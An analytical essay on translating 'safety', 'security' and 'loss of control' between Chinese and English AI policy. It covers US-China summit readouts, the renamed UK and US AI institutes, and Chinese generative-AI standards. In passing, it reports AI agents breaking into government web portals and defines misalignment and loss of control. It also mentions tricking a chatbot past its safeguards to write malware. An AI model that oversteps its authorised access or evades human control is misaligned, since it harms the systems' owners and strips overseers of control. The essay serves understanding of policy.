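# Translating "safety", "security" and "loss of control" between Chinese and English AI policy

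## The words, the documents and the risks they may refer to

Chinese has one common word, anquan (安全), where English has "safety" and "security", and Chinese and American officials now discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) despite this difference. In one such exchange, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the US president, Donald Trump, that their countries should "guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and make sure that AI stays under human control. This is the official English wording, published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

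Xi's wording could refer to at least three kinds of risk. An American engineer who reads "safety risks" will probably think of an AI system that stops obeying the people who run it. A police officer may think of criminals who use AI to plan an attack, and a Chinese censor may think of a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The half about human control seems to favour the engineer's reading, but the police officer and the censor also want humans to be in charge of AI, so it does little to show which risk he meant.

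A second official English account of the same meeting, with the same date, uses "security". The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) says that Xi wants to "prevent the security risks of AI". Both English versions translate anquan. *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN that cites Xinhua, has Xi speaking of 安全風險 (anquan fengxian, "anquan risks"), written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Translators chose between "safety" and "security", so the English wording is poor evidence of what Xi had in mind. Trump's comments don't clarify it either. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum of limits on AI, but when NBC asked what the minimum was, he answered that they had not discussed definitions.

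### Three dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online with very little human intervention. In 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, presents the episode as a concern about unsupervised agents and adds that similar reports about other laboratories followed. The danger would be the same even if everyone who built and ran those agents meant well. In the worst case, humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, which English AI policy calls "loss of control". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had this in mind when he wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand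 times more capable than people. VOA quotes his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. The system itself may work perfectly. If a gang asks it for help with breaking into a power grid's computers and it helps, it has done exactly what its user wanted. The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks* reports that before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts named hacking of national infrastructure and the design of bioweapons as fears that the two leaders share. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identifies terrorists and criminal gangs as the people to fear. States can misuse AI too, and Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) lists the fear that one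 country will turn AI tools into weapons against the other separately from the fear of "rogue systems". Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other, because a system that obeys its user more faithfully is less likely to act against its user's wishes but more useful to the gang.

In Chinese doctrine, political security (政治安全, zhengzhi anquan) means protecting Communist Party rule and the socialist system. If a student asks a Chinese chatbot why the country has one ruling party and it replies with a good argument for competitive elections, an American reader would hardly call that a safety problem, since nothing has broken and nobody has attacked anything. For the Chinese company that runs the chatbot, it is a serious one. In a December 2025 overview, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents, described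 a Chinese technical document on generative AI from February 2024 that names more than 30 risks. Many countries would recognise some of them, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. CSET judged that a draft national standard on the same subject deals with some cybersecurity problems but is mainly about content that the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

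These categories can overlap, because misalignment and misuse are defined by whether the harm starts with the system or its user, while political security is defined by what the harm threatens. A dissident who uses an AI system to write ten thousand leaflets against the Party is, in Beijing's eyes, both misusing AI and endangering political security. A chatbot that criticises the Party unprompted also endangers political security in Beijing's eyes, and it is presumably misaligned too, since it has strayed from what its developers intended. The division is still useful because an American negotiator can readily promise to work against misaligned AI and misuse, but can hardly promise to protect the rule of the Communist Party.

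Lists on the American side support this. US media reported three AI topics for the May summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The Wire China, which relays these reports, cautions that the topics had not been officially confirmed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for the two governments to discuss cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. Political security is on neither list. Some entries fit the three dangers only loosely. An AI system that fails because it was badly built is unreliable but not misaligned, and English speakers would class the failure as a safety problem.

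### The Chinese words

Anquan (安全) combines a character for "calm" with one for "whole", and dictionaries translate it as both "safety" and "security". Anbao (安保), literally "safe" and "protect", is a narrower word for protection against deliberate acts, and specialists in some technical fields use it for "security".

Shikong (失控) means "lose control". Chinese speakers use it for anything that people can no longer control, including cars, crowds and AI systems. Kekong (可控) means "controllable" and describes technology that humans, an owner or the state can direct. Zizhu kekong (自主可控) adds a word for "self-directed" and is usually translated as "indigenous and controllable". It describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

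The character kong (控), "control", also appears in the second half of Xi's November sentence, where AI is to remain 人类控制之下 (renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "under human control".

### Kinds of document and how far they bind

How much weight a reader should give a single word depends on the kind of document it appears in. Lawyers argue over the wording of a treaty, but a press office may choose the same word for a meeting summary with little thought. The table lists the kinds of document in which the words above appear.

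| Kind of document | Who issues it | How binding it is | Who makes the English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | In China, the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Courts and agencies enforce it | State bodies (for reference only) and outside translators; only the Chinese text has force |
| National standard | State standards bodies; for cybersecurity and generative AI, the committee TC260 | Mandatory standards bind; recommended ones bind where a law, a regulator or a contract requires them | Often only outside translators |
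| Technical framework | Expert or standards bodies | No legal force; it guides companies and later rules | Sometimes the issuer, as with China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 (Framework 2.0) |
| Leader's speech | The leader's office | No legal force, though Chinese officials treat the wording as guidance | An interpreter, then the Foreign Ministry or Xinhua |
| Readout | One government | Commits nobody else | The government that issues it |
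| Fact sheet | One government, often the White House | Lists what that government believes both sides agreed or promised | The White House writes in English to begin with |
| Joint statement | Both governments | A political promise, usually without legal force | Both governments, which negotiate the two texts |
| Treaty | Both governments | Obliges states under international law | Negotiators; each language version usually has equal authority |

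Much of what outsiders know about US–China talks on AI comes from readouts. A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, and the other side has not agreed the text. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account as *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). It includes remarks by both leaders, among them Xi's call to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI". The White House had published no readout by the next morning, as Stan (2026) noted in *‘Always under human control’*, so for a while the only official record of what Trump had said about AI in the meeting was the Chinese government's. In that record, Trump wants to strengthen cooperation on AI, but hours before the meeting he had posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". He may well have held both views,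 but a careful reader would not take the ministry's version as Trump's own words.

Readers can easily mistake a readout for a joint statement. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported a White House statement, issued after Xi met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, that "the two leaders" had affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although it describes both men as affirming this, the statement is the White House's alone. Unlike Xi's sentence of November 2026, it has the merit of specifying what humans are to control.

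Some understandings never reach paper at all. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that "SI" makes. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is what Trump and his officials call AI in general. Elsewhere in English the word means a system far more capable than any human, so the American side has brought a translation problem of its own.)

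Governments also talk through unofficial channels. A Track II dialogue brings together experts from two countries who have no power to commit their governments, so if they agree on a definition of "loss of control", neither state is bound by it. In official talks, the participants represent their governments. In May 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Officials don't always have the technical knowledge that Track II participants bring. MacCarthy and Schonander point to official talks in Geneva in 2024 that stalled, and want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

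### Who writes the English

Xi speaks Chinese in public, so an English quotation from him is a translation, even when a newspaper doesn't say so. For instance, the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes him in English as saying at the White House that AI development must be "always under human control".

Sometimes the translators clearly coordinate. When Xi opened the Beijing talks in May 2026, his interpreter's words, as transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), were nearly identical to the English in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). The interpreter asked whether the two countries could provide "more stability" for the world, while both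 written versions have "greater stability". The other differences in the opening lines are about as small, which suggests that all three drew on one prepared translation. Six months later in Shenzhen, Xinhua wrote "safety" where the embassy's text had "security". A translator has to choose an English word for anquan, and these two chose differently, so it would be rash to infer a policy disagreement.

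Xinhua's English wording then spread to other outlets. The state-run newspaper Global Times repeated "safety risks" in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Reuters also wrote of "safety risks", in a report that appeared as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), and Euronews, in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), reported that Xi called for cooperation on "safety". But the Indian news site Rediff (2026) attributed the phrase "security risks associated with AI" to Xinhua, whose English story on the Chinese government's website does not contain it. Perhaps someone made a new translation of Xinhua's Chinese report. Because Xinhua publishes in both languages, words that an English newspaper attributes to it may be Xinhua's own English or someone else's translation.

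Ministries and Xinhua translate what they want foreigners to read. For much of the rest, especially national standards, English readers depend on outsiders such as CSET and DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. These translators have no stake in making a Chinese text sound agreeable abroad, but they are slow, and the delay varies widely. CSET translated the technical document of February 2024 within five weeks, but took nineteen months to translate a draft standard on training data published in April 2024. By then China had issued the final standard, in April 2025, and CSET still had not found a full public copy of it by that December. English readers who wanted to know what anquan required of training data therefore had a new translation of an outdated draft.

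Among outside translators, CSET often translates anquan with both English words, "safety" and "security". It describes the draft standard on generative AI services as a measure to improve the services' "safety and security", although the Chinese title uses anquan only once for the services. Using both words covers both meanings, but it can lead English readers to look for two sets of requirements where the Chinese drafters may have had only one in mind.

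## Safety and security in English, anquan in Chinese

Translating anquan as both "safety" and "security" helps English readers only if they agree on what each word adds. Engineers mostly agree. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, say that safety deals with unintentional harm and security with deliberate harm. English AI policy writers are less careful. In 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, the American government removed "safety" from the name of its own, and English-speaking commentators disagreed about what the British change meant.

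### The engineers' distinction

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps information confidential, prevents tampering and stays available to legitimate users.

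They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number that she computes from the message *m* by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong on the way. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who can intercept the message, rewrite it and compute a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Bob needs Alice to attach a code that depends on both *m* and a secret key *k* that only the two of them know. In both cases Bob may receive a message that Alice didn't write, but a checksum is enough only if nobody is altering the message on purpose.

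AI systems can also be safe but not secure, or secure but not safe. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because a hacker can take it over remotely. A medical system may keep its patients' records secure but be unsafe because its biases lead to bad advice for some of them. The two properties also affect each other. If the hacker drives the car into a wall, a security failure has caused the crash.

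Misuse fits the definitions badly. If a gang tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards and writing malware, it has attacked the system, and Lin and colleagues count this as a security failure. If the gang instead downloads a model with no safeguards and asks it for malware, nobody has attacked the system and the harm is no accident, so on a literal reading the case falls under neither definition. Lin and colleagues do list deliberate misuse among the concerns of security, which seems sensible, since somebody means harm. But "security" then means both protecting an AI system from people and protecting people from somebody who has an AI system.

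### How English AI policy uses the words

Policy documents often put misuse under "safety". Lin and colleagues give the example of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report treats malicious use, such as a gang designing a virus with AI, as a safety risk. It reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to the mid-2000s, when people who worried about AI were mostly thinking of future machines more intelligent than humans. "Safety" was the natural word because the danger came from the machine itself. As ordinary AI systems spread, some researchers began to include hacking and disinformation under "safety" too.

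The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the most advanced AI systems. *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (Axios, 13 February 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that "security" would replace "safety" in the name. The article linked the plan to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a main goal. That week the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

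Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the change the next day. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and added that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the same day, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what they would look into. In most of these crimes, the AI system is the criminal's tool rather than the target. Kyle's "security" is therefore closer to the word in "national security" than to Lin and colleagues' definition. The institute's new partners, which include the Home Office and a defence ministry laboratory, fit that reading.

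Kyle denied that the institute's work would change. Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he cited Bengio's report and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. He called the renamed institute critical to dealing with these risks. An engineer would class an AI system that does harm on its own as a safety problem, but Kyle assigned it to an institute with "security" in its name.

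The AI Security Institute kept the abbreviation AISI when "Safety" in its name became "Security", and its website still describes the goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to help keep people safe. The Indian Express reported this under the headline *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

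Outsiders interpreted the new name in three ways. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treats "safety" as the wider term, because it includes misinformation and AI's effects on society. On that reading, the institute's scope had apparently shrunk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which misdates the change to January 2025, says the name reflects a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

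Kyle's statement to Parliament is evidence against TechRadar's "pivot to cybersecurity", while the defence laboratory and a new team on criminal misuse support AI Now's reading. The emphasis probably did shift towards misuse, but work on misbehaving models continued. Nobody could have learned this from the name alone. Kyle may mainly have wanted to avoid what "safety" had come to suggest in British and American politics, which was bias, free speech and the policing of what chatbots say. Both his speech and the press release explicitly set those subjects aside.

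On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute when he turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "safety" appears only as part of the old name, while "security" appears throughout, with more than one meaning. The center will help companies improve the security of their AI systems, which is the sense Lin and colleagues use. It will also test whether AI could endanger national security, for instance through cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and look for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) sees a turn from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. He is probably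 right about the priorities, since Lutnick put "pro-innovation" in the announcement's title, but much of the testing Lutnick described would also have suited an institute with the old name.

Britain's change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" would be mostly lost in Chinese translation. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American institutes. They searched Chinese sources for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", 人工智能安全研究所 and 人工智能安全研究院, which differ only in the last character, part of the word for "institute". Both contain anquan (安全), which also means "security", so "AI Security Institute" translates into the same characters. To show the change, a Chinese journalist would have to print the English names beside the Chinese or add an explanation.

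The American change, by contrast, is obvious in Chinese, because anquan disappears from the name. A Chinese official who read only the translated names might conclude that the US had given up on anquan and that the UK had changed nothing. The conclusion about the UK would be close to what Kyle said about the institute's work.

### What anquan means

Anquan means being free from danger or threat, whatever the source. The Chinese for "seat belt" is 安全带 (anquandai), an "anquan belt", and the UN Security Council is the 安全理事会 (anquan lishihui), the "anquan council". To a Chinese speaker, anquan has the same meaning in both, just as "free" does to an English speaker in "a free afternoon" and "a free country". German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, and German engineers who need the distinction often borrow the English words.

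In most conversations, the word before anquan makes clear whether it means safety or security. 交通安全 (jiaotong anquan, "traffic anquan") is about collisions, and 国家安全 (guojia anquan, "state anquan") is about threats to the country. English speakers distinguish food safety, which means that food won't make people ill, from food security, which means that people have enough to eat. Chinese makes this distinction by changing the word for food. Food safety is 食品安全 (shipin anquan), with a word for food as a product, and food security is 粮食安全 (liangshi anquan), with a word for grain.

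Chinese authors show the same habit when they write in English. In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) write about AI from a school of safety engineering in Changsha. They list fields in which people now apply AI, including information security, financial security, traffic safety, food safety and power safety. Ordinary Chinese uses *anquan* in all these names, so they had to choose between "safety" and "security" each time, and for these fields English has a customary choice. Their choices are harder to explain further down the list, where they write "agricultural safety" but "commercial security". Agricultural *anquan* could be about tractor accidents or about a foreign power cutting off the seed supply, and English has no customary usage to help readers tell which is meant.

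Like agricultural anquan, AI anquan (人工智能安全, rengong zhineng anquan) does not show whether the technology it names is the source of the danger, the target or the tool. Wu and colleagues include all three. They divide the subject into problems in AI systems themselves, the use of AI to improve safety and security in other fields, and new problems that AI creates as it spreads, and they want a university discipline for each. A factory camera that detects a worker without a helmet would belong to the second group. English speakers might call the camera "AI for safety", but they probably wouldn't call it "AI safety".

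The rest of the sentence usually helps show whether anquan means safety or security. If a Chinese regulator writes about AI anquan and then mentions hackers who steal a model, readers can tell that it means security. Short phrases that stand alone, especially titles, slogans and single sentences in a leader's speech, are harder to interpret, and they are also the phrases that foreigners are most likely to quote.

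### Fields in which Chinese keeps the senses apart

Some professions can't rely on context to show whether *anquan* means safety or security. A nuclear plant needs one set of rules against leaks and another against theft, often with different staff and inspectors, so people who write these rules in Chinese need two terms. They have distinguished the two in several ways.

| Field | Protection from accidents | Protection from deliberate acts |
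|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants and materials, in the usage of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 核安全 (he anquan) | 核安保 (he anbao) |
| Civil aviation, in the usage of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 航空安全 (hangkong anquan) | 航空保安 (hangkong baoan) |
| Shipping, in international maritime rules | 海上安全 (haishang anquan) | 海上保安 (haishang baoan) |
| Control systems in factories and vehicles | 功能安全 (gongneng anquan), "functional safety" | 信息安全 (xinxi anquan), "information security" |

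The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses anbao for "security", so a cracked pipe falls under he anquan and uranium theft under he anbao. In aviation and shipping, the international term is baoan (保安), which is anbao with its two characters reversed. The Chinese title of the international ship and port security code, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, uses baoan for "security". In everyday Chinese a baoan is a security guard, so the word already suggests keeping people out.

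Chinese engineers who build control systems distinguish safety from security by putting a different word before anquan. Gongneng anquan (functional safety) means that a protective function works when someone needs it. For example, if a worker's hand enters a press, a sensor should detect it and the press should stop. If the press keeps moving because the sensor is broken, the engineers call it a failure of gongneng anquan. If an intruder switched the sensor off through the company network, it is also a failure of xinxi anquan (information security). This works well enough, but only because both speakers have learnt the full terms.

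In the nuclear field, aviation and shipping, anquan has kept the accident sense, and a narrower word, anbao or baoan, covers protection against hostile acts. But Chinese officials can still use plain anquan to mean security, even in the nuclear field, where the vocabulary is clearest. Between 2010 and 2016 world leaders met four times at the Nuclear Security Summits, which President Barack Obama started to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. In the IAEA's usage, the subject of these summits was he anbao. The Chinese government called them 核安全峰会 (he anquan fenghui), "nuclear anquan summits", and Xi also spoke of he anquan when he set out China's approach to the subject at the 2014 summit in The Hague. In 2019 the Chinese government used the same phrase, he anquan, in the title of a white paper whose official English title was *Nuclear Safety in China*.

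The narrower term, anbao, was known in Beijing. China and the United States jointly built a centre there to train people in guarding nuclear material, and its Chinese name contains he anbao. Specialists evidently use anbao when they run a specialist institution, while diplomats and leaders keep to the ordinary word, anquan. Xi's AI statements come from leaders and diplomats, so the fact that they don't use anbao is not evidence that he means only accidents.

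Anbao would not transfer easily to AI either. To most Chinese speakers it suggests guards, gates and the policing of large events, so "AI anbao" would probably bring to mind facial-recognition cameras. It would also describe misuse poorly, because a company that refuses to help a customer build a weapon isn't guarding anything in the usual sense.

### One Chinese name, several English ones

Chinese has no separate words for "safety" and "security" in AI, so translators choose between them case by case, and their choices are clearest in titles. An early example is a white paper on AI anquan by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. DigiChina published a partial translation as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). An American who saw "Security" in that title would expect a paper about hackers.

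The white paper uses one word, anquan, where an English speaker would need at least three or four terms. DigiChina translates it as "security", which here covers hacking and much else. The paper begins its history with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people, and treats them as part of a long effort to make AI "more secure and ethical". An English-speaking AI researcher would say "safer". "Algorithmic security risks" include defects in the model, which don't require an attacker. Mass unemployment is a "societal security risk", and dangers to the political system come under "national security". "Security" also covers useful things that AI can do for the state, such as detecting intruders on a network, censoring harmful content and monitoring public opinion.

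DigiChina sometimes switched to "safety" where English usage requires it. The white paper recommends "safety supervision pilots" for self-driving cars and household robots, since "security supervision" would have suggested guards. Elsewhere, one paragraph uses both "public security" and "public safety" for what is presumably the same Chinese phrase. It isn't careless for a translator who must choose an English word for every anquan to choose the one that sounds right in context, but readers then see distinctions that may not be in the Chinese.

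The February 2024 generative AI document that lists more than 30 risks has two English titles. TC260, which issued it, translated the Chinese title as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", while CSET titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). CSET's translators say in a note that they departed from the official title because the Chinese drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, and only secondarily deliberate abuse or sabotage.

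This reason is fair under the engineers' distinction, which CSET applies with some care. The translation changes to "security risks" where the document tells companies to watch for AI that could write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But the distinction doesn't suit the document's rules on political content. A company would see a chatbot's praise for multi-party elections as an accident, so "safety" is defensible, but a censor who fears that such answers weaken the state might find TC260's "security" more accurate.

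TC260 may not have thought hard about using "security" in February. It is a cybersecurity committee with anquan in its own Chinese name, and people who work on cybersecurity naturally write "security" first. Seven months later, in September, it issued a framework for managing AI risks, which Elmgren and Guest cite by its English title, *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese title again uses plain anquan. If "security" had been a deliberate signal to foreigners, the change to "safety" would need some explanation. Perhaps the later document, which also covers loss of control, was closer to what foreigners call AI safety, or perhaps someone else did the translation.

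In their list of references, Elmgren and Guest avoid the choice by translating anquan in Chinese titles as "safety/security", which they say saves time. This is a sensible compromise there, but it would be awkward in a long report or a treaty negotiation.

Word order can change in translation too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and calls the network an association.

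The founders knew the literal English translation of the name. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who has long warned about extreme risks from AI, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Somebody therefore seems to have moved "Safety" ahead of "Development" in the English name between September and February. Singer and colleagues find that the body's main purpose is to represent China in international discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI. The order in each language may therefore have been chosen to suit its audience.

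That may be true, but the Chinese word order is weaker evidence than it looks. "Development and anquan" is a fixed pair in Chinese politics, and in its documents the Party constantly calls on officials to balance the two, in that order. A Chinese committee choosing a formal name would have been very unlikely to reverse it, whatever its members thought about the dangers of AI. Official English translations of the Party's phrase usually render anquan as "security", because it covers everything that might threaten the country. The association's Chinese name may remind Chinese readers of that older phrase, whereas its English name resembles the British institute's former name.

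Some Chinese authors use both English words for anquan. Wu and colleagues call their subject "security and safety" and shorten it to "SS", which gives them phrases such as "SS issues" and "SS intelligence". China's official list of academic subjects includes a field whose English name, Safety Science and Engineering, translates anquan as "safety" alone. Wu and colleagues report that a branch on AI joined this field in January 2024, and they call the branch "Intelligent SS". The branch's English name therefore uses two nouns where the parent field's uses one, although nothing in the article suggests that the branch covers a second subject. "SS" reflects the breadth of anquan, but a foreign reader still has to look at the example to tell whether a given "SS problem" concerns accidents or attacks.

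### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the United Nations

The English title of General Assembly resolution 78/265 refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The United States drafted the resolution, China was among the more than 120 countries that sponsored it, and the UN adopted it without a vote in March 2024. Because anquan means both "safe" and "secure", a translator into Chinese had to find another word for "secure" to avoid writing anquan twice in a row.

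The Chinese title has 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai). Anquan translates "safe" and zhide xinlai means "worthy of trust", but the word used for "secure" is kekao (可靠), which means "reliable". Someone translating the Chinese title back into English without seeing the original would write "safe, reliable and trustworthy", which has no separate word for protection against attack.

The translator could in principle have used anbao for "security". The Chinese name of the UN Department of Safety and Security, which protects UN staff and buildings, uses anquan for "safety" and anbao for "security". But anbao is a noun for protective work and doesn't readily serve as an adjective for an AI system. "Anbao AI systems" would sound like AI systems that do protective work. Kekao is a normal adjective, it reads well beside the other two, and Chinese officials already used it about technology.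 It was probably the least bad choice for a translator who wanted a title that was easy to read aloud.

Whether anything is lost depends on how one reads anquan. The word includes protection from attackers, so a Chinese reader can take it to mean both "safe" and "secure". Kekao then adds that the system will work dependably, which English speakers would mostly consider part of safety. The two titles have roughly the same meaning but divide it differently among their words. The Chinese version is also the work of UN translators, whose job is to produce an equally official text in each of the organisation's languages, so the choice of kekao is little evidence of what Beijing wanted.

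The resolution is not binding, but diplomats like to reuse phrases that both governments have already accepted. An American negotiator might put "safe, secure and trustworthy" into a new draft and mean "secure" as a promise to protect AI models from theft. The Chinese delegation could in good faith accept the UN's Chinese wording, which has "reliable" where the English has "secure". The Americans would then have to argue that anquan already included the promise.

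## What anquan covers in Chinese AI standards and rules

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to satisfy regulators that the service is anquan. Regulators and their advisers give their most detailed account of what that involves in a national standard for generative AI, which lists 31 anquan risks. Most of them concern what a chatbot says, and none concerns an AI system that escapes human direction. Chinese experts discuss that danger in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force.

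### The national security doctrine

In April 2014 Xi introduced the 总体国家安全观 (zongti guojia anquan guan), which is translated into English as the "comprehensive national security concept" or the "holistic approach to national security". He named eleven fields that the state has to keep anquan. Political security came first, and the others included territory, the economy, culture, ecology and nuclear matters.

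China wrote the doctrine into its National Security Law the next year. Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, unity, territory, the people's welfare, sustainable development and other major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats. The definition also includes the ability to maintain that condition. It doesn't require an enemy, so a flood or a banking collapse could count as a national security threat. In practice, "state power" (国家政权, guojia zhengquan) means the political system that the Party leads. Article 3 makes political security the "root" of national security work, the people's security its purpose and economic security its basis.

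An official who has learnt this doctrine won't be surprised that a rule about chatbots begins with subversion. But the doctrine defines only national security, and anquan is a broader term. Traffic anquan, for example, is still about collisions, and a regulator who writes "AI anquan" may or may not have national security in mind.

The law does not mention AI, although Article 34 lets the state add to its national security tasks as the country's needs change. By the early 2020s, official lists of national security fields had grown from eleven to about twenty, with AI and data among the additions. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI anquan. The call appears in a chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers workplace accidents, food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its placement therefore doesn't show whether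 the Party was worried about accidents or enemies.

Specialists have also begun to treat AI anquan as a subject of its own. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on the governance of AI anquan, contrasts it with the older fields of network anquan and data anquan. The blue book comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank behind the white paper that DigiChina translated. It says that with AI, the risks take more varied forms, the defences are still experimental, testing is harder and existing management methods fit badly. It evidently doesn't treat AI anquan as just another branch of cybersecurity, which is one reason to be wary of always translating anquan as "security".

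### Thirty-one risks

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires an anquan assessment for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but doesn't specify a method. TC260 provided one in its technical document of February 2024. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes that document as a clear standard for the assessment.

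The later national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; title shortened), was published in April 2025 and took effect that November. It is a recommended standard, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. But it supports the filing procedure that companies must go through, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

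The standard treats a piece of training data or a chatbot's answer as anquan if it contains none of the 31 risks. The table shows how these risks are divided into categories, and the minimum number of filter keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each category.

| Category in the standard | Number of risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
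| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | none | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | none | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 |

These minimums come from the numbers set for each risk, such as 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values". The keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries in total and the question bank at least 2,000, so companies choose much of the content of both.

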